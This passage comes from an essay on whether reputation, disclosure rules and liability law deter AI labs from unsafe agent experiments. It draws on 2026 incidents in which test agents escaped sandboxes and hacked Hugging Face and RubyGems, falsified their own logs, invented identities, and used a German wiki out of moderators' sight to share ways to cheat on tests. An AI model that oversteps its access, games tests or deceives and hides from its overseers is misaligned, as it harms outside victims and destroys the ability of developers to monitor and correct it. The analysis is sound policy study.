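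The companies in these studies were victims of hackers, whereas OpenAI's own agents did the hacking in July 2026, so the studies are a better guide to what would happen if a lab's agents exposed its customers' data than to what happens when they harm outsiders. One result is still encouraging for people who rely on self-interest. After losing financial information, firms became 19 percentage points more likely to have their boards monitor company-wide risk, and bonuses became a smaller part of the chief executive's pay. Managers are more likely to weigh a possible loss if their board is watching for it and their own pay depends on it.

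### OpenAI's fortunes after July 2026

OpenAI is privately owned, so it has no daily share price from which to estimate its reputational penalty. The alternative is to look at how customers, investors, staff and politicians behaved after the company admitted its role on July 21.

*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes the security researcher Jake Williams asking why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again if the cause turned out to be poor control of its own tests. OpenAI's August report showed that poor control was a large part of the cause. But according to *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), even Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had attacked, joined OpenAI's trusted access programme and became a customer for those models' defensive abilities.

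Hugging Face may have done this because it wanted better tools for the next attack, rather than because it trusted the lab. During the attack, American models had refused some of the company's defensive requests because the requests looked like hacking, and it had used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, instead.

Those refusals also created a commercial problem. In late July, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that frustration over the refusals prompted the alliance, though the newsletter considers it mostly a lobbying effort. Any customers who moved to open models because of the refusals would have been reacting to OpenAI's product restrictions rather than its careless testing. Anthropic, whose models had similar restrictions, could lose customers in the same way.

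OpenAI's plan to go public suffered a more visible setback. On September 13, The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company would not list that year and was prioritizing safety. *IPO Delayed* (Duprey, 2026) reported that Altman called a 2026 listing "ill-advised". By December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027.

OpenAI was also struggling to raise money privately. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that in September the company hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than expected, so it cut its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had raised about $11 billion by early December, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones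 IPO* (2026).

The timing suggests that the cut of about 11% in OpenAI's target valuation had causes other than the July break-in. OpenAI set the higher target in September, when investors already knew about the break-in and could read the technical report. Little new information about it came out between then and December. Shares in AI companies, however, fell sharply in October and November as investors worried about how the industry would finance itself and whether its spending would pay off. A cut of this size is unsurprising in such a market.

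The September target was what OpenAI hoped to get, though, and investors may have been more worried about the break-in than the company realised. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic helps a little, since both were seeking investors in the same falling market. By November 19, Anthropic was already testing demand for its shares while OpenAI waited, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why OpenAI's IPO Is Likely Slipping Into 2027* (2026), so the general fall in AI shares can't fully explain OpenAI's delay.

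But the two companies also differed financially. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's operating losses were nearly 24 times as large as Anthropic's, which would make many investors hesitate even if no agent had ever left its sandbox. Anthropic had also disclosed incidents of its own, so this is not a comparison between a lab with incidents and a lab without them.

These figures may still include some effect of the break-in. OpenAI's target valuation fell by at least $150 billion. If investors' reaction to the break-in caused even 1% of that fall, it reduced the target by at least $1.5 billion, which is at least 100 times the estimated cost of the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack. The evidence is too weak to distinguish a penalty of that size from no penalty.

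The delay also means that the coming share sale will give OpenAI a reason to avoid another scandal for longer.

The evidence about staff is thinner. Several senior safety employees had left OpenAI by late August, but some may have left for other reasons, including disagreements that began before July. Employees across the industry also petitioned for AI development to slow down. When reporters asked Altman about the petition during a visit to Congress in August, he called it "very important" and said OpenAI had taken part in wording it, according to notes reproduced in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. Staff can put pressure on a lab because experienced researchers are hard to replace, but a petition to the whole industry does not punish OpenAI in particular.

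Altman's visit also suggests that OpenAI kept its political standing. He came to preview a new model and was due to meet several senior officials. When asked whether the Hugging Face attack had come up, he said, "Not really." The White House had also sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft of its plan for testing advanced models.

Some members of Congress did react strongly. The day after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut down their models. Klonick reports that it would apply to companies with $500 million in AI revenue whose models took at least $100 million of computing power to train, and would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. If it passed, OpenAI's competitors would have to comply too.

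One company's failure can also reduce trust in its competitors. In Kamiya and colleagues' data, other companies in the same industry lost an average of 0.37% of their value in the three days around a cyberattack. When people respond to one lab's accident by trusting every lab less, the lab responsible bears only part of the reputational damage. This gives its rivals a reason to want higher standards for everyone, but it leaves the careless lab with less reason to raise its own.

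### Did the break-in advertise OpenAI's models?

Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, argues that OpenAI used the incident to its advantage. In its July statement, the company described models so capable and persistent that they had escaped a sealed environment. It could have put more emphasis on its own decisions to remove safeguards and trust a weak sandbox. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," Klonick writes. The statement came when investors expected a share sale soon.

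Klonick argues that a frightening account of a product can help sell it, which the historian Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype". Klonick does not think that OpenAI staged the attack. But critics who repeat the company's most impressive claims as warnings spread the same message about its power. Klonick also worries that lawmakers who accept the frightening account will focus on switching off dangerous models, when the more ordinary problem is that a company ran a test badly.

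Platformer rejects a cruder version of the argument, popular on social media, that the whole affair was a marketing stunt. It points out that OpenAI had lost control of its models and taken days to notice, and that law enforcement had become involved. It accepts that OpenAI might gain something from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' ability, but doubts that this outweighs the risk of having a model it can't control. The newsletter's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

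Later events mostly support this reply. Klonick wrote on July 29, before OpenAI paused some of its training, published its technical report and postponed its listing. OpenAI lost research time during the pause, and the report described missed warnings, which were bad publicity. If the July statement was meant to help OpenAI sell shares in 2026, it did not achieve that.

But Klonick's point matters for deterrence even if OpenAI lost more than it gained. Unlike a chemical spill, a break-in demonstrates a skill that some buyers want. To use invented amounts, if a lab loses $300 million of business from customers who trust it less but wins $200 million from customers impressed by its models, its reputational penalty is only $100 million. The gain would probably shrink or disappear if agents destroyed people's data or shut down a hospital. But when an accident is embarrassing rather than disastrous,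 new business from the publicity could offset a good part of the lost business.

### Why a lab may have more to lose than a polluter

The best argument for relying on reputation is that customers can learn something about the product from how an agent behaves towards strangers. A bank that gives an agent access to its computers has reason to worry if a similar agent broke into another company, whereas a buyer of electroplated metal can ignore what the factory puts in the sewer because it does not affect the plating. One of the two models in the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale.

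Labs also depend on trust more than most manufacturers do. Businesses give them confidential data, and governments are increasingly giving agents access to military and intelligence systems, as Kahn and Forlini note. These customers could suffer enormous losses if an agent attacked them, so they may leave after an accident that would not bother the buyer of a cheaper or less powerful product. The most widely used labs also have so many customers and suppliers (OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, for example) that an agent that chose targets unpredictably could easily hit one of them.

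Even a weak reaction is expensive for labs this large. If an accident reduced the value of a $1.25 trillion company by 0.1%, its owners would lose $1.25 billion. A precaution costing $50 million would then pay for itself if it made the accident just four percentage points less likely. The owners' loss could exceed the full harm from a break-in like the one in July, so the lab would have enough reason to be careful even if it never paid the victim anything. The studies of pollution can't rule out a reaction this small, because a 0.1% change is far smaller than ordinary movements in share prices.

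This argument works only if customers see a careless test as evidence of a dangerous product, and a lab can give them good reasons not to. For example, OpenAI found that its ChatGPT set-up can make break-ins much rarer. A customer who believes that finding may sensibly keep buying, because the product has protections that the test lacked. Those protections don't help outsiders who are exposed to the test. As a lab gets better at protecting its customers from its agents, those customers have less need to worry about what the same agents do to strangers.

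Large customers, such as banks or government departments, could close this gap by refusing to buy from a lab unless it also monitored its internal tests. They could ask an independent auditor to check. A customer that expects the next escape to harm it has a selfish reason to insist on this. Other customers would have to use their bargaining power to protect someone else, when they could use it to get a lower price.

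## Whether anyone finds out: detection and disclosure

Customers, investors and courts can punish a lab only for accidents they know about and can connect to it. Let *d* be the probability that somebody discovers an accident and traces it to the lab. The expected penalty is *d* times the penalty the lab would face if caught. If that penalty is $20 million and *d* is 0.25, the threat deters the lab about as much as a certain loss of $5 million.

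In the accident model's worked example, a lab that is certain to lose $20 million if an accident happens spends $0.69 million on precaution and accepts a 5% risk of an accident. If the same lab expects an accident to lose it only $5 million, the first dollar it spends on precaution reduces its expected losses by only 50 cents. It therefore spends nothing on precaution, and the risk stays at 10%.

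A court could in theory make up for this by raising the penalty to $80 million, since a one-in-four chance of paying $80 million averages $20 million. Customers don't make this adjustment, because they react only to the accidents they read about.

A victim can fail to notice an attack, or notice it and fail to trace it. In 2026, some victims noticed nothing, while others noticed an attack at once but could not tell who was behind it.

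### The break-ins Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic's agents entered the systems of three outside organizations between April and July 2026, and the company did not know until it searched its test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's admission of July 21 prompted the search. On July 23, staff stopped all cybersecurity tests and began reviewing the records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By July 24, they had found six runs in which agents had broken into real systems.

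Anthropic sent notices to the three organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. It had reached two of them by then, and neither had noticed anything.

The most serious break-in exposed login credentials and several hundred rows of a live database. In another case, an agent published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers in about an hour. The public registry hosting the software automatically detected and removed it, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own records.

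The search took about a day, and some of the evidence was about three months old, so Anthropic could have found the break-ins much sooner if it had had a reason to look. But only about one run in 23,500 involved a break-in, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing at least one. Software that checks every run therefore raises *d* far more than a spot check does.

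The records also contained clear warnings. In four of the runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the system it had reached was real, then carried on. Anthropic accepts that watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. As in OpenAI's July test, the filters and monitoring that protect the commercial product were off. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what the agents did.

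The July review covered only cybersecurity tests. The visa applications and the false police tip did not become public until October.

### One contractor and three labs

All three July cases involved Irregular, a security-testing company that labs hire to build realistic but fictional networks for agents to attack. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did have it, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic's agents, unlike OpenAI's, did not have to break out of anything, and for much of the time they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

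Neither company had checked the connection thoroughly. When a lab and a contractor share responsibility for a test, each can assume the other has checked that the network is closed. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own, which is sensible because the lab chooses the contractor and can insist on a check.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from three of Irregular's clients, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, compromised outside organizations during the firm's tests. OpenAI said one of its models entered a real website because the site's address happened to match the name of a fictional target. Willison (2026) dates that statement to August 5 in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*.

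Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into an organization that Meta has not named. According to a U.S. Senate letter (2026), Meta disclosed this on August 5, but Fortune (2026) credits the technology news site The Information with the first report a day later. Who spoke first matters a little, because a company deserves more credit for candour if it discloses an incident itself than if it confirms a journalist's story.

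Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it has corrected the fault and taken the required steps to notify the affected parties, and that its audit is continuing. But the company would not tell a reporter whether any other clients had had the same problem, according to Martin (2026) in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

A shared contractor can both raise and lower *d*. Once one client finds the fault, the others know where to look, and Anthropic's notice to Irregular probably helped bring the OpenAI and Meta cases to light. But a contractor depends on its clients for business, so it has a commercial reason to keep their secrets. If a fourth lab's agents also attacked someone through Irregular's networks, that lab's reputation has not suffered for it so far.

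### RubyGems and the German wiki

RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language, noticed the attack almost immediately. On May 11 and 12, agents submitted more than 2,000 software packages. RubyGems closed new registrations on May 12, removed more than 500 malicious packages the next day and reopened registration on May 16. One of its security staff called the incident a "major malicious attack". Nobody publicly linked the attack to OpenAI for another four months.

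Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) made the link in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, published on September 11. They worked from the packages, hundreds of which had "oai" in their names. They also found smaller bursts of activity in late May and on June 18. The agents had tried to obtain users' credentials, but the researchers could not tell whether the agents had succeeded. In May, security companies could not work out the attack's purpose, since the information the agents collected was already public.

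The researchers' evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the RubyGems attack was circumstantial, but OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had been involved, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI described the agents' tasks as benign, which may be true, but RubyGems still had to turn away new users for four days. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on September 15 that OpenAI was looking into the researchers' findings.

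According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible for the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a blog post named after their report, sees two possible explanations. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face break-in, or it knew about the attack and chose not to disclose it. The difference matters for deterrence because a lab that cannot find its own accidents needs better records and monitoring, while one that hides them needs a stronger reason to disclose them.

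In another case from the same period, OpenAI seems to have stayed silent. Its agents spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board, where they made more than 15,000 edits and shared ways to cheat on tests. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say when it had learned of the incident.

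Independent researchers noticed that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. They concluded that staff had probably found the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI stopped the harm without telling the public. That was better than letting it continue, but it gave customers nothing to react to.

The table gives the main dates, with the Hugging Face break-in for comparison. All of them are in 2026.

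| Incident | Event | Discovery | Disclosure of the lab's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic found the break-ins on July 23–24 | July 30 |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May 5 to June 18 | RubyGems noticed by May 12; researchers later traced the attack to OpenAI | September 11 |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | About two months, including June | Moderators began deleting pages in June; OpenAI staff reportedly knew weeks before the disclosure | September 4 |
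| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 9–13 | Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16; OpenAI made the connection on July 20 | July 21 |
| Website in an Irregular test (OpenAI) | Before August 5 | Before August 5 | August 5 |
| Organization in an Irregular test (Meta) | Before August 5 | By August 5 | August 5 or 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute tests | Before August 5 | By August 5 | By August 5 |

These cases are not enough to estimate *d*, because nobody can count the accidents that are still hidden. But they do indicate where tracing fails. Hugging Face and RubyGems each noticed an attack, but neither publicly named the lab before the lab itself or outside researchers did. The best evidence was in the labs' own logs.

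When outsiders did trace the agents, it was partly through luck. The agents at RubyGems put what looks like an abbreviation of OpenAI's name on their work, and about half of the accounts on the wiki had names that referred to the company. Agents that left no such labels would be harder to trace, and the wiki agents were already trying to hide from the site's moderators. A lab therefore has a good deal of control over *d*, since it decides what to record and how thoroughly to search. A lab that expects lawsuits may prefer not to search at all.

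### A similar failure at a public body

Commercial pressure cannot explain every such failure, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had one too. It reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately connected its test network to the internet and switched off the labs' cybersecurity filters.

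In the most serious episode, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and tried unsuccessfully to influence people who maintain open-source software. The institute found no real-world harm, and no agent escaped from its sandbox.

The institute has no model to sell and no share price to protect, so the profit motive probably did not cause its trouble. It seems to have misjudged what the agents would do with the access it gave them, much as OpenAI misjudged its own sandbox. The case is still consistent with the theory of externalities, because a public body that tests agents on an open network also puts strangers at risk and would not automatically pay for the damage. Removing the profit motive does not raise *s*, the share of the harm that the tester bears.

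The comparison has limits. The institute knew its network was open, while the labs believed theirs were closed, and no outsider is known to have lost anything. The institute also reported the actions itself.

### What the reporting laws require

A law can raise *d* by requiring labs to report accidents they would otherwise keep secret. Three American states have passed such laws: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Only California's was in force in July 2026. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the New York law, which sets a 72-hour deadline for reports, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that the Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027.

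All three laws require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) divides the definition into four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

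The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer, and it has three conditions. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in met all of them:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents did bypass restrictions, but it was unclear in July whether they had tried to hide this or had simply used every means available.
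- The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill and not deception, so the break-in arguably met this condition.
- The incident must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the limited damage at Hugging Face is a long way from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

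Their argument dates from July, when little was known about the agents' behaviour. Some later findings strengthen the case that the agents were deceptive, but they don't make the condition about catastrophic risk any easier to meet. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR reported in late August that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs.

Arnold and Llerena also object that, under the law, a developer must work out whether its model was deceptive and how much danger this implies before it knows whether it has to report. Outsiders would need the report to answer those questions.

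California officials have since interpreted the law similarly. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Mission Local adds that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German wiki incidents either. An official's reading does not bind a court, but a lab could reasonably rely on it when deciding whether to report an incident.

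The law's damage threshold for reporting is very high compared with the damage an escaped agent has done so far. An agent could apparently do $900 million of damage to other companies without anyone having to report it, as long as it injured nobody and did not deceive its developer in the way the law describes.

Even a legally required report may do little for market discipline. The bill gives developers 15 days to file one, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, but the bill's text, from the California Legislature, exempts the reports from public-records requests. The state can act on what it learns, and its attorney general can seek civil penalties from a developer that breaks the law, but customers and investors may still hear nothing. Confidentiality has a purpose, since a detailed report could help other attackers, but a confidential report does not raise *d* for a customer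 deciding whether to leave.

SB 53 does give the state some view of what happens inside labs. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries describe what a lab thinks could go wrong, so a lab that believes its sandbox is sealed may have little to report.

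Pressure to change the California law grew over the summer and autumn. OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

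European law goes further, Nolan explains, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but would not say when. The Commission therefore had an account of an incident that American lawmakers were still asking about. Two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer.

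### Whether it pays to be candid

As California interprets SB 53, OpenAI and Anthropic both published more in July and August than the law required. Anthropic reported how many runs it had searched and described its own oversight failures, and OpenAI released a technical report that included warnings its staff had missed. People who trust self-interest to deter unsafe experiments can fairly cite this as evidence that labs sometimes find openness worthwhile.

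Suppose a lab discovers an accident that nobody else has traced to it. Disclosing the accident brings the ordinary penalty for certain, while staying silent brings a larger penalty with probability *d*, the chance that someone else exposes it. In the data on American cyberattacks, the two penalties were about 0.7% and 3.6% of a company's value. On those figures, silence costs less on average only if *d* is below about 0.19. If *d* is 0.25, silence costs an average of 0.9% of the company's value, compared with 0.7% for disclosure.

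That is close to a tie, and the comparison probably makes disclosure look better than it is, since the hidden attacks tended to be more serious. A lab that doubts anyone will trace the accident has a financial reason to say nothing.

OpenAI's record roughly fits this calculation. It admitted its role at Hugging Face after the victim had gone public and called the FBI, when the chance of being identified was high. It confirmed the wiki and RubyGems incidents only after outsiders had published evidence. But there are other explanations. OpenAI said it regarded the wiki incident as misalignment (an AI system failing to follow human intentions) similar to cases it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for what to report. It may also not have known about the RubyGems incident.

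Self-interest alone explains Anthropic's disclosure less well, because the victims it managed to contact had noticed nothing. Anthropic did have some self-interested reasons to disclose. Once it had warned the victims and Irregular, the story was likely to get out. OpenAI had also just admitted something worse, so Anthropic could compare itself favourably. Its post lists the differences, including that its agents used an open connection and that its newest model stopped once it identified the target as real. Still, Anthropic could have avoided all of this by not searching, and it deserves credit for searching.

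Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Meta received a letter from the Senate within days of its disclosure, and California's attorney general announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. A lab that never searched its records would have attracted neither, and might even look like the safest to a customer comparing labs by their published incidents.

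Voluntary disclosure also lets the lab decide what outsiders may examine. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups' access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that they want to stay on good terms with the company. Even accurate findings from these groups can omit what customers most want to know.

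Labs cannot fully control what becomes public, because their employees can talk. Staff accounts helped Reuters report the wiki incident, and a lab with many employees may reasonably expect that someone will eventually speak. SB 53 protects employees who report possible violations, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). But if the law does not require a lab to report a break-in, keeping quiet about it may not be a violation, and an employee who reveals it may not be protected.

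## Whether the victims can make the lab pay

A victim who learns which lab's agent did the damage can ask a court for damages, which are payments to make up for its losses. Damages raise the internalised share, *s*, by adding other people's losses to the lab's own. Suppose an accident costs the lab *O* and costs outsiders *V*, and the lab expects to pay outsiders a fraction *q* of what they lost. Then:

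*s* = (*O* + *q* · *V*) / (*O* + *V*)

In the invented accident, agents destroy $500 million worth of other people's data and the lab itself loses $40 million. If nobody sues, the lab's share of the total loss, *s*, is about 0.07. If the victims recover 30% of their losses on average, *s* rises to about 0.35. In the accident model's worked example, a lab with a share of 0.05 spends nothing on precautions, while a lab with a share of 0.25 reduces the risk of an accident from 10% to 2%. Courts can therefore make a lab much more careful without compensating every victim in full.

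Bessent's claim that liability is the best guarantee of safety depends on *q* being reasonably high. Nobody knows what *q* is for an escaped experiment, because the first lawsuits over one began only in the autumn of 2026. American victims have four main legal routes, all of which judges and legislators developed for other kinds of accidents.

### Negligence

Ramakrishnan, who teaches tort law at Yale, writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. (A tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue.) To win a negligence case, the victim must prove that the lab owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

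Hugging Face would have unusually good evidence that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI has admitted that its staff missed or dismissed several warnings before the attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices.

Most of this evidence exists only because OpenAI published it. A victim of a more secretive lab would have to sue and obtain the records through the court. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports a further warning from Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, that carelessness is harder to prove while people still disagree about what counts as reasonable AI safety practice. But it also quotes Anat Lior of Drexel University, who says courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself. If a self-driving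 car runs a red light, for example, a court may not need to examine its software.

A lab might not escape liability by showing that its competitors also ran tests without monitoring. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most other tugs had none either, but the judges decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

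The kind of harm is a bigger obstacle, because American courts usually let people sue over carelessness that injures them or damages their property, but not over carelessness that only costs them money. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this economic loss rule to a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, that had driven thousands of residents from their homes for months. Local businesses had lost customers, but they could not recover the lost income through a negligence claim because the leak had not damaged their property. The judges worried that if they allowed such claims, they would have no sensible place to stop, since almost everyone who trades with a damaged community loses something.

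Hugging Face spent most of its effort investigating and rebuilding. It could argue that the agents damaged its property by taking control of its servers, but courts disagree about whether altered software or data counts as damaged property. People affected less directly would have weaker claims. Hugging Face's users lost time replacing their access tokens, and developers who could not register with RubyGems for four days may have lost business, but neither group suffered physical damage.

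### Ramakrishnan's two repairs

Ramakrishnan calls this gap the "remedial black hole". In one of his examples, a careless developer's sales agent defrauds a customer, who is left with nobody to sue. A human seller who did this would be liable for fraud, which requires intent. The AI system is not a legal person, so the customer cannot sue it. The developer did not intend any fraud, and carelessness that causes only financial loss usually gives the victim no claim.

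An agent that breaks into a computer network creates the same problem. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty of care, so that developers must take reasonable care not to release agents that do things the law would treat as a crime or an intentional tort if a person did them. A victim could then recover financial losses from a hack without proving that anyone at the lab intended it. Because the duty would cover only serious wrongdoing, an ordinary software bug would not allow everyone who lost money to sue, which partly answers the worry behind the economic loss rule.

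The proposal refers to *releasing* agents, but OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage, so courts would need to apply the same duty to agents that escape. This would fit the rest of Ramakrishnan's argument, which favours negligence partly because it can cover risky internal use, stolen models and models a lab gives away.

His other proposal, a malfunction doctrine, would let a victim who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could still find for the lab. In a stronger version, the lab would have to prove that it had been careful.

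Ramakrishnan expects that victims of really bad behaviour could usually find evidence of carelessness even without the malfunction doctrine, so the doctrine would mainly save them money. As an invented example, suppose a company has lost $4 million and has an even chance of winning it back, but would have to spend $2.5 million on lawyers and technical experts. It would lose $500,000 on average by suing, so it doesn't sue. If the doctrine cuts those costs to $500,000, suing is worth $1.5 million on average, and the lab has a reason to offer a settlement. The effect would be greatest for small victims, whose claims are the easiest for a lab to ignore.

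### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, proposes the simpler rule of strict liability. The victim of an escaped agent would have to prove that the agent caused the harm, but not that the lab was careless. Courts already apply this rule to activities such as blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected no matter how careful the crew is. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, argues that advanced AI poses a similar risk to computer networks because its abilities are growing quickly and its guardrails will always be imperfect.

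Porcaro would also let a victim collect the full amount from either the company hosting a model or the company using it. In an internal experiment, these are usually the same company. The rule might help more when a lab and a contractor run a test together, as in the Irregular cases, because the victim would not have to work out which of them left the network open.

Porcaro admits the argument might fail in court. Judges have traditionally used the category for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, and the argument would require them to extend it to stolen data and financial loss. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers, at least if they consider AI socially useful.

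The evidence from the July break-in is another problem for Porcaro's argument. The usual legal test is whether a serious risk remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. If better monitoring could have prevented the attack, as OpenAI's own findings suggest, the experiment looks more like careless driving than careful blasting. The argument would better fit a more capable model that no affordable sandbox could contain.

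Ramakrishnan's broader objection, which also arises in the accident model, is that strict liability may discourage developers from offering powerful tools that help people who never pay for them. A court applying a negligence standard can consider those benefits when it decides what care was reasonable.

Porcaro's example of dynamite partly answers this objection. Blasting for tunnels and mines is useful too, and companies still do it even though they have to pay for the damage. Porcaro also argues that under a negligence rule, judges and juries may have to understand cutting-edge research before they can decide what reasonable care was, while strict liability avoids the question.

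The malfunction doctrine would deal with much of that last problem, because the victim could rely on the agent's behaviour as evidence. The two proposals would then differ mainly when an agent escaped even though the lab had taken good care. Porcaro would make the lab pay, while Ramakrishnan would generally leave the victim with the loss. Porcaro's rule gives labs more reason to limit the number of dangerous experiments, but Ramakrishnan's is less likely to stop useful ones. On present evidence the disagreement matters less than it seems, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had monitored its agents well when the agents went beyond their permitted limits in 2026.

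### Product liability

Under product liability law, a victim harmed by a defective product may not have to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. A court has dismissed a product liability claim that Delta brought against CrowdStrike.

Even a court that treated AI models as products would have trouble applying product liability law to an internal test, because the law covers companies that sell or distribute products commercially. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol to customers, but not the copies it was testing, and it had never sold the research model. Sacks's advice to rely on product liability therefore works poorly for experiments.

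Whether a lab sells a model can also determine whether regulation applies. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's AI rules may not cover the research model that OpenAI blames for the attack.

### Computer-crime law and intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law under which a jury convicted Robert Morris, also allows victims to sue. A company can sue if it lost at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating an attack and restoring its systems. Those losses are difficult to recover in a negligence case.

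But most of the offences in the act require someone to have entered a computer intentionally. Morris knew that his worm would enter other people's machines but misjudged how much harm it would do. OpenAI says in its technical report that its agents' actions were "unintended" and came from their attempts to solve the test. Nobody has produced evidence that an employee wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. The act also bars civil claims for negligent design of software, so a victim cannot simply prove carelessness instead of intent.

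If an experiment escapes by accident and causes purely financial losses, the victims may therefore have no claim under either negligence law, which excludes most such losses, or computer-crime law, which excludes most accidents.

A court would probably not treat OpenAI's conduct as intentional, because knowing that an agent might reach the internet is different from knowing that it will attack another company. A victim could still argue that OpenAI knew enough, since it kept running a test that rewarded hacking after staff had seen agents reach the internet.

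Another approach is to treat the agent like an employee, since employers generally pay for wrongs their staff commit at work. Ramakrishnan sees serious difficulties with this, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort in the ordinary sense.

Pearce's argument that the break-in was a simple trespass also has a weakness. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected a trespass claim against a former Intel employee who had sent thousands of emails to its staff. The emails wasted employees' time but did not damage Intel's computers or stop them from working properly. Under that ruling, Hugging Face could not recover its investigation costs by showing only that agents had looked around. It would have to show something more, such as that the agents took over servers.

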